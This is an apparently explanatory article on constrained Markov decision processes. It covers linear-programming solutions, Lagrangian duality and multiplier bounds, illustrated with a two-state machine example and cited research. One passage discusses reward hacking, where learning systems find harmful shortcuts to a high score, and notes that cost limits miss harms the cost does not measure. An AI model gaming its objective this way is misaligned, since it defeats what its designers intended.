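# Constrained Markov decision processes: how they are solved and tested in synthetic experiments

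## What a constrained Markov decision process asks for

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions under uncertainty. At each step, a decision-maker observes the current situation, picks an action, receives a reward and incurs one or more costs. The task is to find a rule for picking actions that maximizes reward over time while keeping each accumulated cost, on average, within its limit.

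Many engineering problems take this form. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, give the example of a wireless network whose controller should send as much data as possible while keeping average connectivity above a target rate. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) lists a similar trade-off in factories, between production speed and machine wear. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, the costs usually represent danger. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, apply the model to robots that must stay within a safety budget even while they are learning.

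*Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) is the standard source. It studies a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. The controller minimises one cost subject to inequality constraints on the others. Routledge's listed contents for the book already include the linear programmes and the Lagrangian approach that current algorithms use.

### States, actions and policies

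Without the limits, a CMDP is an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), a model that operations researchers have used since the 1950s. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$ and a transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$, which is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A reward function $r(s,a)$ assigns a number to each action in each state, and a distribution $\rho$ gives the probability of starting in each state.

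A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of taking each action in each state. A deterministic policy assigns probability 1 to one action in each state.

Rewards arrive for ever in the standard version, so their plain sum could be infinite. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, fixes this by shrinking a reward that lies $t$ steps ahead by the factor $\gamma^t$. A reward of 1 at every step then adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. The return of a policy is the expected value of this discounted sum:

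$$V_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The expectation averages over everything random: the starting state, the transitions and the policy's own draws.

### Adding the limits

A CMDP adds cost functions $c_1,\dots,c_m$ and a limit $d_i$ for each. The expected cumulative cost $V_{c_i}(\pi)$ has the same formula as the return, with $c_i$ in the place of $r$. The problem is then

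$$\max_\pi\; V_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{c_i}(\pi) \le d_i \;\text{ for } i = 1,\dots,m.$$

Papers use different sign conventions for the constraint, which causes confusion. Lu and colleagues use a "constraint reward" whose expected total must be *at least* $b$. Flipping the sign of that reward turns it into a cost with limit $-b$. If the constraint reward lies between 0 and 1, subtracting it from 1 instead gives a nonnegative cost. With $\gamma = 0.9$, requiring a connectivity total of at least 8 is the same as requiring a disconnection total of at most 2, because the two totals add up to 10.

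Two other versions are common. The finite-horizon version stops every sum after a fixed number of steps, and the average-reward version replaces the discounted sums with the long-run reward and cost per step. *Asymptotic properties of constrained Markov decision processes* (1993) studies, among other limits, how finite-horizon problems converge to the infinite-horizon problem.

### A machine that needs rest

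A two-state example can show most of what is peculiar about CMDPs. A machine starts in the state "ready", the discount factor is 0.9, and the cost limit is 5.

| State | Action | Reward | Cost | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ready | run | 1 | 1 | ready |
| ready | rest | 0.2 | 0 | cooling |
| cooling | wait (the only action) | 0 | 0 | ready |

Always running gives a return of 10 and a cost of 10, twice the limit. Always resting gives a reward of 0.2 at every second step, so its return is $0.2/(1-0.81) \approx 1.05$, at a cost of 0. These are the only deterministic policies, since "ready" is the only state with a choice, so always resting is the only deterministic policy that meets the limit.

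Something better must lie between them. An operator who counts steps could run the machine six times and then rest it for ever. This plan has a cost of about 4.7 and a return of about 5.2, nearly five times the return from resting alone. A seventh run would raise the cost to 5.2, over the budget of 5. But the plan leaves about 0.3 of the budget unused, and it depends on a count of past steps, which a policy as defined above does not have. Linear programming finds exactly the highest return available at a cost of at most 5, along with a randomised policy that achieves it using only the current state.

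### Feasibility and the Slater condition

A policy is feasible if each of its costs is within the corresponding limit. If the limits are too low, a CMDP may have no feasible policy. With a single constraint, this is easy to check by finding the policy with the lowest cost, ignoring the reward, and comparing that cost with $d$. Finding that policy is an ordinary MDP problem. For the machine, the lowest cost is 0, so any limit of 0 or more can be met.

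Checking whether any policy can satisfy several constraints at once is harder, since the policy that minimises one cost may exceed the limit on another. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on what constraints add to the ordinary model, shows that when policies may randomise, the check is still a set of linear inequalities, which computers can solve in polynomial time if the problem is well-conditioned. If policies must be deterministic, the check is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general.

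The proof turns any directed graph with $N$ vertices into a decision process whose states are the vertices and whose actions are the outgoing edges, with a reward of 1 for each departure from one chosen vertex. A deterministic policy either never returns to that vertex or returns every $m$ steps, in which case its discounted total reward is $1/(1-\gamma^m)$. Two constraints, an upper and a lower bound, can force this total to equal $1/(1-\gamma^N)$. Only a tour that visits every vertex exactly once satisfies both, and deciding whether a graph has such a tour is NP-complete.

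Most theorems about CMDPs assume the Slater condition, which is somewhat stronger than feasibility. It requires a policy $\bar\pi$ that satisfies every constraint strictly, so that $\zeta_i = d_i - V_{c_i}(\bar\pi) > 0$ for every $i$. The margin $\zeta_i$ is called the Slater constant. Lu and colleagues treat it as a measure of how hard the problem is, and their upper bound on the multiplier, the weight that a Lagrangian method puts on cost, is proportional to $1/\zeta_i$. For the machine, always resting gives a Slater constant of 5, the largest possible in this example. If the limit were 0.1, the constant could be at most 0.1. If the limit were 0, the problem would still be feasible, but the Slater condition would fail.

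Wendl and colleagues assume in their analysis that the *optimal* policy is strictly feasible, meaning that its cost is strictly below $d$. This is stronger than assuming that some strictly feasible policy exists.

### What a limit on an average covers

The constraint $V_c \le d$ limits the expected cost, so a single run may exceed $d$ by a lot. Suppose the operator tosses a biased coin on the first morning, then runs the machine forever with probability 0.4 and otherwise rests it forever. The expected cost is 4, which satisfies the constraint, but four machines in ten end up with a cost of 10. This may be fine for someone who owns a thousand machines with one maintenance budget, since the average over so many runs will be close to its expectation, but it is a poor guarantee for someone who owns a single machine.

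If costs are never negative, the constraint also gives some protection for single runs. By Markov's inequality, the share of runs with a cost of $k$ or more is at most $V_c/k$, so under a limit of 5, at most half of the runs can cost 10 or more. This bound is weak, because using it to guarantee that at most 5% of runs reach a cost of 5 would require the designer to lower $d$ from 5 to 0.25.

Discounting also allows plans that eventually stop resting the machine. Suppose the machine rests four times, which takes eight steps, and then runs forever. The discounted cost is $0.9^8 \times 10 \approx 4.3$, well within the limit. A ceiling of one half on the long-run average cost per step would exclude this plan.

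The average also runs over starting states, so a low cost from one start can offset a high cost from another. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* has a two-state example in which only the first step counts. Restated in terms of costs, a process that starts on the left can either stay, with no reward or cost, or move right, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. A process that starts on the right incurs a cost of $-1$. The average cost must not exceed 0. If every run starts on the left, moving is never allowed. If a quarter of the runs start on the right, the process may move in a third of the runs that start on the left, and if half start on the right, it may always move. The best behaviour on the left therefore depends on how often the process starts on the right, whereas in an ordinary MDP one policy is best from every start.

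When the concern is a single bad run, designers can limit its probability instead. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a constraint that keeps the probability of the cumulative cost exceeding a threshold below a small $\epsilon$. A related form, the joint chance constraint, limits the probability that the process enters an unsafe state at any time during an episode. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that many robotics requirements, such as a cap on the chance of a collision, are naturally of this type and are not equivalent to limits on expected cumulative cost.

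A probability is the expectation of a variable that equals 1 if the bad event happens and 0 otherwise. But that variable depends on the whole run and is generally not a sum of per-step costs, which standard CMDP theory requires. For example, suppose two robots run episodes of 100 steps. The first enters a forbidden zone for one step in every episode. The second spends all of one episode in 100 inside the zone and avoids it in the other 99. Both average one bad step per episode, but the probability of entering the zone during an episode is 1 for the first robot and 0.01 for the second.

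One direction of the comparison does hold. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the inequality

$$\mathbb{P}\left[s_h \in S_{\text{unsafe}} \text{ for some } h\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h} \mathbb{I}(s_h \in S_{\text{unsafe}})\right],$$

where the right-hand side is the expected number of bad steps, without discounting. An additive limit can therefore stand in for a chance constraint, at the price of caution. To keep bad episodes of 100 steps below 5%, it would hold the average share of bad steps below 0.05%. Limiting that share to 5% is not enough: *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) calls conditions of this sort necessary but not sufficient for safety over a whole run. The gap closes when failure ends the run, as a crash does, because then at most one step can incur the cost.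 Kushwaha and colleagues point out that the expected cost is then essentially the failure probability, though a discount factor still makes late failures count for less than early ones.

An even stricter kind of limit must hold in every state the process visits, with probability 1. Torque limits on a robot arm are an example, since exceeding them even once can wreck the hardware. For the machine, a ceiling of 0.5 on the cost of each step would forbid "run" and leave a return of 1.05. A CMDP can express such a rule if each violation has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0, because a non-negative cost averages zero only if it is zero with probability 1. But the Slater condition fails when the limit on a non-negative cost is 0, so much of the theory for ordinary CMDPs no longer applies.

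### A limit or a penalty weight

An older and simpler way to discourage cost is to subtract it from the reward. The designer picks a weight $w$ and solves the ordinary MDP with reward $r - wc$. Kushwaha and colleagues object that the weight needs tuning and that no particular choice guarantees that the policy meets the constraint.

In the machine example with $w = 0.5$, always running scores $10 \times 0.5 = 5$, which is higher than resting, so the cost is 10. With $w = 0.95$, running scores only 0.5, resting scores higher, and the cost is 0. The weight may also need to change when the price of the product does. If the price doubles, so that a run earns 2, a weight of 0.95 gives running a score of 10.5 and the cost returns to 10. A limit of 5 means the same thing before and after the price change, and it is in units of wear, which an engineer can look up or measure.

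Wendl and colleagues also argue that separating the objective from the safety limit prevents reward hacking, the tendency of learning systems to find harmful shortcuts to a high score. That seems right for harms that the cost function measures, because a higher reward can't make up for exceeding the limit. But the system can still exploit shortcuts just as easily if the cost function doesn't measure the harm they cause.

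For the machine, the best policy jumps from a cost of 10 to a cost of 0 at some weight between 0.5 and 0.95, and no weight on either side of the jump yields a policy that has a cost of about 5. This seems to conflict with the reward hypothesis, which the blog post attributes to the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton. On one reading, the hypothesis holds that a single reward function is enough for whatever we want an intelligent agent to do, in which case some weight should reproduce any given limit.

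## Solving a known CMDP exactly by linear programming

A designer who knows the transition probabilities can use linear programming to find the highest return within the limits, without searching for a weight. Linear programming maximises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities.

Return and cost are not linear in the policy's action probabilities, so a linear program cannot use those probabilities as its variables. If the operator runs the machine with probability $p$ whenever it is ready, the expected cost is $p/(0.19-0.09p)$. At $p=0.5$ the cost is about 3.4, whereas a linear cost would be 5, halfway between the costs of always resting and always running. The problem becomes linear when a policy is described by how often it takes each action. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, use the term "hidden convexity"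 for problems like this, which are non-convex in the policy but convex in other variables.

### Counting visits

The occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ is the expected discounted number of times that it takes action $a$ in state $s$:

$$\mu(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{P}(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

The process is always in some state and taking some action, so the entries of $\mu$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for the machine. Each visit to the pair $(s,a)$ earns $r(s,a)$, discounted by the same factor $\gamma^t$ that $\mu$ already contains. The return is therefore

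$$V_r(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, r(s,a),$$

and the same formula with $c_i$ in place of $r$ gives each cost. Both are linear in $\mu$.

Not every table of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure, because the process has to arrive in a state before it can act there. Take the total number of discounted visits to $s$, summed over actions. Starting in $s$ contributes $\rho(s)$. Every other visit follows some action $a'$ in some state $s'$ one step earlier. That action leads to $s$ with probability $P(s \mid s',a')$, and the extra step costs one more factor of $\gamma$. Hence, for every state $s$,

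$$\sum_a \mu(s,a) = \rho(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, \mu(s',a').$$

These are the flow equations. Conversely, any non-negative solution of them is the occupancy measure of some policy, so the CMDP is equivalent to the linear programme

$$\max_{\mu \ge 0}\; \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to the flow equations and} \quad \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, c_i(s,a) \le d_i \;\text{ for all } i.$$

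To turn a solution back into a policy, divide each entry by the total for its state:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\mu(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \mu(s,a')}.$$

If the total is zero, the policy never visits that state, so any action can be chosen there. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) takes both the equivalence and this recovery step from a theorem in Altman's book.

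Many papers multiply $\mu$ by $1-\gamma$ so that its entries add up to 1 and form a probability distribution. The limits must then be multiplied by the same factor, but Kushwaha and colleagues rescale the measure and leave $d_i$ unchanged. Applied as written to the machine example, their programme would place a limit of 5 on a cost that is at most 1, so the constraint would never bind.

### The machine, solved

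Let $x$ be the discounted count of "run", $y$ that of "rest" and $z$ that of "wait". Every run of the process starts in "ready". The machine enters "cooling" only after a rest, so the flow equation for "cooling" is $z = 0.9y$. The one for "ready" is

$$x + y = 1 + 0.9x + 0.9z.$$

Substituting for $z$ leaves one equation, $0.1x + 0.19y = 1$. The linear programme is then to maximise $x + 0.2y$ subject to this equation, $0 \le x \le 5$ and $y \ge 0$.

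Running is a better use of the machine's time than resting, so $x$ should be as large as the limit allows. At $x=5$ the equation gives $y = 0.5/0.19 \approx 2.63$, and the return is $5 + 0.2 \times 2.63 \approx 5.53$, compared with 1.05 for always resting. The policy runs the machine with probability $5/(5+2.63) = 19/29 \approx 0.655$ whenever it is ready.

On this line, each extra unit of permitted cost adds $17/19 \approx 0.895$ to the return. Economists call this rate the shadow price of the limit, and it appears as the multiplier in Lagrangian methods.

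### Why the best policy may have to randomise

The solutions of the flow equations form a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at some corner, so an ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions always has a deterministic optimal policy. A cost limit can cut off part of the polytope and create new corners that don't correspond to any deterministic policy. For the machine, the polytope is the line segment from always resting ($x=0$) to always running ($x=10$), and the limit cuts it at $x=5$. A limit of 10 or more would remove none of the segment, so always running would be optimal.

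Kushwaha and colleagues associate randomisation with multiple constraints, but as the machine shows, one is enough.

The number of constraints determines how much randomising is necessary. A corner solution has at most as many positive entries as the programme has constraints, not counting the requirement that $\mu$ be non-negative. The lecture notes *Linear programming formulation* use this to explain why an MDP without cost limits needs no randomising. Such an MDP has one flow equation per state. If the process visits every state, each state needs at least one positive entry, so each gets exactly one and the policy is deterministic. Adding $m$ cost limits allows at most $m$ more positive entries, so the policy randomises in at most $m$ states. For example, a CMDP with 10,000 states and two cost limits has an optimal policy that is deterministic in at least 9,998 states.

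*Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves the same bound for countably many states and compact action sets, provided a feasible policy exists. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves it for long-run averages in finite models, assuming that each deterministic policy has a single set of recurring states, which it eventually reaches from any starting state. The bound applies to corner solutions, which the simplex algorithm returns. If several corners are equally good, an interior-point solver may stop between them and return a policy that randomises in more states than necessary.

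This limits the reward hypothesis for the machine, because a single reward function can make the constrained optimum an optimal policy but can't make it the only one. Whatever reward function the designer chooses, the resulting MDP has a deterministic optimal policy. If running with probability 19/29 is optimal for that reward, then both actions must be equally good, so always running and always resting are optimal too.

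### Plans with the same averages

The programme's optimum is also the best return available to policies that remember the past. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) shows that for every policy, even one that depends on the whole history, some policy that uses only the current state has the same occupancy measure, and therefore the same return and costs. An operator who counts steps can thus achieve a return of at most 5.53.

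Equal occupancy measures do not mean equal behaviour, however. The following plans for the machine all have $x=5$ and $y\approx2.63$:

| Plan | Expected cost | Expected return | Standard deviation of cost in one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a fair coin once, then always run or always rest | 5 | 5.53 | 5.0 |
| Run with probability 19/29 whenever ready | 5 | 5.53 | 1.4 |
| Run six times, run a seventh time with probability 0.59, then always rest | 5 | 5.53 | 0.26 |

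The linear programme can't be used to distinguish the coin toss from the counting plan, because $\mu$ contains only expectations. But the cost is 0 or 10 under the coin toss and 4.7 or 5.2 under the counting plan.

The counting plan randomises once and then follows a fixed rule. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows more generally that there is always an optimal policy that becomes stationary and deterministic after some step. Before that step, randomising adds at most one extra action per constraint. A randomised policy that depends only on the current state may have to keep randomising for ever.

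For long-run averages with a single constraint, a policy that may depend on the past doesn't need randomness to be optimal. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that a round-robin type of schedule is optimal. If the machine's average cost per step must be at most one half, repeating the cycle "run, run, rest, wait" costs exactly one half per step on average and earns 0.55 per step, the highest possible average.

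### What the programme needs, and where it stops

The programme has one variable for each state-action pair, one equation for each state and one inequality for each cost limit. Any standard linear programming method can solve it, including the simplex algorithm and interior-point methods, as *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes for ordinary MDPs. Belomestny and colleagues point out that linear programming takes time polynomial in the length of the problem's description when all the inputs are rational numbers. A model with 1,000 states and 10 actions has 10,000 variables, an ordinary size for a solver.

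However, the description itself grows very fast. If twenty of these machines share one cooling line in a factory, so that each machine's recovery depends on how many others are cooling, there are about a million joint states and $3^{20}$, or roughly 3.5 billion, state-action pairs. With continuous states, such as a robot's joint angles, the occupancy measure is no longer a finite list of numbers, and *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that algorithms designed for tables then fail.

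*Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2018) approximates a large constrained MDP by a finite one, using the linear programme rather than the dynamic programming equation. That equation finds the best action in each state from the values of the states that may follow, and approximating it is the usual way to handle large MDPs. According to the paper, this method does not carry over to constrained problems. The states share a budget, so how much cost a policy should incur in one state depends on how much it incurs in all the others.

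Some average-reward problems have no linear programme. Yu, Baek and Lee (2026) study weakly communicating CMDPs, in which some policy can get from any recurring state to any other, but a given policy may not. For example, in a problem with two states, each with the actions "stay" and "move", spending half the time in each state without ever moving satisfies the average-reward flow equations. But the policy read off this solution always chooses "stay", so the process never leaves its starting state. Discounting avoids the problem because the starting distribution $\rho$ appears in the flow equations.

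Linear programming also requires $P$, which a learning system usually doesn't know. In an artificial CMDP, the experimenter sets these probabilities and can therefore compute the true optimum, while the learner sees only samples. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) computes the exact optimum of a small CMDP and uses it only to score the learned policies.

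### Learning through the programme

When $P$ is unknown, the simplest way to use the programme is to estimate the probabilities from data and solve as if the estimates were true. However, the optimum usually lies right on the limit, so small errors in the estimates can produce a policy that breaks the constraint. Suppose the machine skips the cooling step after one rest in five, and the operator has missed this. The machine is then ready more often than the model predicts, and running it with probability 19/29 gives a cost of about 5.25 instead of 5.

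Bai and colleagues deal with this by tightening the limits slightly during learning. Their algorithm assigns a Lagrange multiplier to every flow equation and every cost limit. It draws state-action pairs, uses a simulator to sample one next state for each, and updates both the occupancy measure and the multipliers from these samples, without estimating $P$ as a whole. It then averages the occupancy measures and normalises within each state to get a policy. They prove that, with a suitable margin, the policy is within $\epsilon$ of the best return and violates no limit after a number of samples that grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. In the best earlier guarantee with zero violation, the number of samples grew as $1/\epsilon^5$. Making the error ten times smaller therefore takes about a hundred times more samples under the new bound, compared with a hundred thousand times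 more under the old one. However, the new algorithm needs a simulator that accepts any state and action as input, while the algorithm behind the earlier guarantee did not.

The journal version, *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Concave Utility Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2023), extends the method to concave objectives and convex constraints on the occupancy measure. One such objective is the entropy of the states visited, which rewards a policy for exploring evenly. The method's sample count exceeds a known lower bound for zero violation by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which leaves little room for a better algorithm when the discount factor is moderate. *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) starts from the same linear programme but seeks bounds that depend on the particular CMDP, since an easy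 problem may need far fewer samples than the hardest one of the same size.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework Under a Linear Programming Formulation*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, presents the linear programme as an alternative to Lagrangian methods, which it criticises as unstable and sensitive to their settings. In its experiments, the algorithm achieves near-optimal returns within the constraints and is less sensitive to tuning than standard baselines. But the algorithm is a stochastic primal-dual method, so it also adjusts Lagrange multipliers in small steps. The linear formulation makes the underlying problem convex but does not by itself make those steps stable, so the claim of robustness rests on the experiments.

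## The Lagrangian and why its duality gap is zero

Lagrangian methods replace the limit on cost with a price. For a policy $\pi$ and a price $\lambda \ge 0$, called the multiplier, the Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(V_c(\pi) - d\bigr).$$

The Lagrangian applies a penalty of $\lambda$ for each unit of a policy's cost above the limit and a bonus of $\lambda$ for each unit below it. If there are several limits, each has its own multiplier and term.

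For a fixed $\lambda$, the Lagrangian is the discounted sum of $r - \lambda c$ plus the constant $\lambda d$. Maximising it over policies is therefore an ordinary MDP problem with reward $r - \lambda c$, which any MDP algorithm can solve. This is the same as subtracting cost with a fixed weight $w=\lambda$. The constant $\lambda d$ doesn't affect which policy is best, but it makes the results for different values of $\lambda$ comparable.

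### The dual function

The dual function is the highest value of the Lagrangian at each price:

$$D(\lambda) = \max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda).$$

For every multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, $D(\lambda)$ is an upper bound on the constrained optimum, which is the best return of any policy with $V_c \le d$. The Lagrangian of such a policy is at least as large as its return, and $D(\lambda)$ is the maximum of the Lagrangian over all policies. The dual problem is to find the $\lambda$ that gives the lowest bound, and the duality gap is the difference between that bound and the optimum.

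$D$ is also convex. The Lagrangian of any one policy is a straight line in $\lambda$ with slope $d - V_c(\pi)$, and the maximum of a family of straight lines is always convex. A search over $\lambda$ therefore can't get stuck in a local minimum. It also involves few variables, since a CMDP with a million states and two limits has only two multipliers. But each evaluation of $D$ takes a lot of computation because it requires solving a whole MDP.

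For the machine, only the two deterministic policies matter, since one of them is always optimal in an ordinary MDP. With a limit of 5,

$$D(\lambda) = 5\lambda + \max\bigl(10(1-\lambda),\; 1.053\bigr).$$

| Multiplier $\lambda$ | Lagrangian of always running | Lagrangian of always resting | $D(\lambda)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.05 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 3.55 | 7.5 |
| 17/19 ≈ 0.895 | 5.53 | 5.53 | 5.53 |
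| 1 | 5 | 6.05 | 6.05 |
| 2 | 0 | 11.05 | 11.05 |

The lowest bound is 5.53, at $\lambda = 17/19$. Linear programming gave the same value for the constrained optimum, so the machine problem has no duality gap.

The optimal multiplier is the shadow price from the linear programme, so raising the limit from 5 to 6 raises the best return by 17/19, to 6.42. No policy can beat the constrained optimum by more than $\lambda^*$ times its excess cost. Always running exceeds the limit by 5 and gains 4.47, which is exactly this maximum. If the price of the product doubles, so that a run earns 2, the optimal multiplier rises to 1.895, and solving the dual problem gives this new weight without the designer having to find it.

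### Why there is no gap

Most non-convex problems have a duality gap, and the machine example has one if the operator cannot randomise. The best feasible policy is then to always rest, which has a return of 1.05. The dual function doesn't change, because deterministic policies attain the maximum of the Lagrangian at every multiplier. Its lowest upper bound is therefore still 5.53, which leaves a gap of 4.47.

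Allowing randomisation closes this gap. The usual theorem of convex optimisation doesn't show this, because it requires the return to be concave in the policy, and the return isn't concave. For example, a machine that runs with probability one half whenever it is ready has a return of 4.14, which is below 5.53, the midpoint between the returns of the two deterministic policies.

The plot of return against cost, however, is a straight line from (0, 1.05) to (10, 10). For example, running with probability one half costs 3.45 and gives the point (3.45, 4.14) on this line. Equal changes in the probability move the point unequal distances along the line. In larger problems, the achievable pairs of cost and return fill a convex region instead of a line.

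*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) uses this to prove that the gap is zero for discounted problems with compact, possibly continuous, sets of states and actions. The proof assumes bounded rewards and costs and the Slater condition, and policies may use any probability distribution over actions in each state. The result was already standard for problems with finitely many states and actions, and *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites Altman's book for it.

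With one limit, the proof goes as follows. Let $P(d)$ be the best return under the limit $d$. Take two limits $d_1$ and $d_2$ with their best policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and average the two occupancy measures with weights $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. Occupancy measures form a convex set, so some policy has this average as its own occupancy measure. Return and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, so the new policy has the averaged return and at most the averaged limit as its cost. Hence

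$$P\bigl(\alpha d_1 + (1-\alpha) d_2\bigr) \ge \alpha P(d_1) + (1-\alpha) P(d_2),$$

which means that $P$ is concave. At any point inside its range, a concave curve has a straight line that touches it there and lies nowhere below it. The slope of that line is an optimal multiplier, and the height at which it touches the curve is both $P(d)$ and $D(\lambda^*)$.

The Slater condition keeps $d$ away from the left end of the curve, where the touching line might have to be vertical. With finitely many states and actions, linear programming duality gives a zero gap whenever a feasible policy exists, even without the Slater condition, but the condition is still needed to keep the optimal multipliers bounded. For example, if the machine's limit is 0, $D(\lambda)$ equals the optimum of 1.05 at every $\lambda \ge 17/19$, so the optimal multipliers have no upper bound.

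### Policies with limited parameters

A robot's controller can't store a separate distribution for each of infinitely many states. It uses a neural network or some other formula with finitely many parameters, and the occupancy measures that such a formula can produce need not form a convex set. Paternain and colleagues therefore have a second theorem. It assumes that for every policy, some setting of the parameters gives action probabilities that differ from it by a total of at most $\epsilon$ in each state. Under that assumption, they show that the lowest dual value over the parametrised policies is at most the true optimum and falls short of it by at most

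$$\bigl(B_0 + \lambda_\epsilon B\bigr)\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $B_0$ and $B$ bound the reward and the cost of one step, and $\lambda_\epsilon$ is the optimal multiplier for a slightly tighter limit.

This bound seems to lack a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The lemma behind it concerns occupancy measures scaled to add up to 1, and converting them into returns divides by $1-\gamma$ a second time. Suppose a process earns 1 per step until it takes a fatal action, and every parametrised policy takes that action with probability at least 1%. Then $\epsilon$ is 0.02, and with $\gamma=0.9$ the best return drops from 10 to 9.17. The printed bound allows a loss of only 0.2, and the corrected one allows 2. The loss still shrinks in proportion to $\epsilon$, so the qualitative conclusion still holds, but long horizons require much greater accuracy than the printed bound implies. *Risk-Averse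 Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) applies the same theorem, also with only one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, to constraints on measures of risk.

The assumption on $\epsilon$ is also demanding. Paternain and colleagues concede that commonly used networks mostly output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance. Such a network, however large, can't represent a policy that turns left half the time and right half the time. The theorem also bounds only the dual value and does not guarantee that a policy found during the optimization meets the limit.

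Their experiment uses a small grid in which an agent must cross one of two bridges to reach a goal. The shorter route uses an unsafe bridge, which the agent must avoid with 99% probability. When a shortest-path algorithm solved the MDP exactly for each value of the Lagrange multiplier, the duality gap effectively vanished. The gap shrank more slowly when a single gradient step replaced the exact solution. Grouping neighbouring cells, so that the policy had to behave the same way throughout each group, widened the gap, and with very coarse groups the agent failed to learn the task.

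### How the Slater constant bounds the multiplier

An algorithm that searches for the optimal price needs to know how far to look. Ding and colleagues derive a bound from any strictly feasible policy $\bar\pi$ with Slater constant $\zeta = d - V_c(\bar\pi)$. At every price, the dual function is at least as large as the Lagrangian of $\bar\pi$:

$$D(\lambda) \ge V_r(\bar\pi) + \lambda\zeta.$$

At the optimal multiplier the left-hand side equals the constrained optimum $V_r^*$, because the gap is zero. Rearranging gives

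$$\lambda^* \le \frac{V_r^* - V_r(\bar\pi)}{\zeta}.$$

For the machine, the policy of always resting has $\zeta=5$, so the bound is $(5.526-1.053)/5 = 0.895$. The bound equals the multiplier exactly in this example because always resting maximises the Lagrangian at that value.

A learner usually doesn't know $V_r^*$ in advance, but rewards between 0 and 1 give returns between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so it can use the looser bound $\lambda^* \le 1/((1-\gamma)\zeta)$. For the machine, this bound is 2 when the limit is 5 and 100 when the limit is 0.1, although the true multiplier is 0.895 in both cases. A smaller Slater constant therefore widens the range that an algorithm using this bound has to search, even when the multiplier stays the same.

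With several limits, the same argument bounds the sum of the multipliers if one policy satisfies every limit by the same margin. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) states the bound as 1 divided by that margin, which is correct when returns are scaled between 0 and 1.

### The right price does not pick the right policy

Paternain and colleagues' conclusion that solving the dual gives the solution of the constrained problem is true for the optimal return, but often not for the policy.

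At $\lambda=17/19$, always running and always resting have the same Lagrangian value, so an MDP solver may return either policy. Always running incurs twice the allowed cost, and always resting earns a fifth of the possible reward. Changing $\lambda$ to another fixed value doesn't help.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this with rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks each move with probability one third, Alice's expected winnings are zero whatever she plays. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper and win, so only the uniform strategy is safe for her. In a CMDP, the multiplier corresponds to Bob's strategy. If the machine always runs, raising $\lambda$ lowers the Lagrangian without bound. If it always rests, lowering $\lambda$ to 0 reduces the Lagrangian to 1.05. Running with probability 19/29 uses exactly the budget, so the term containing $\lambda$ is zero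 and changing $\lambda$ does not affect the Lagrangian.

Such ties occur whenever every optimal policy of the CMDP randomises. Entropy regularisation breaks them by adding to the objective a small bonus for randomness in the policy.

### The monitoring problem

Two years after proving the zero-gap theorem, the same four researchers gave an example in which the optimal multipliers carry no information about the optimal policy (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021, *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*).

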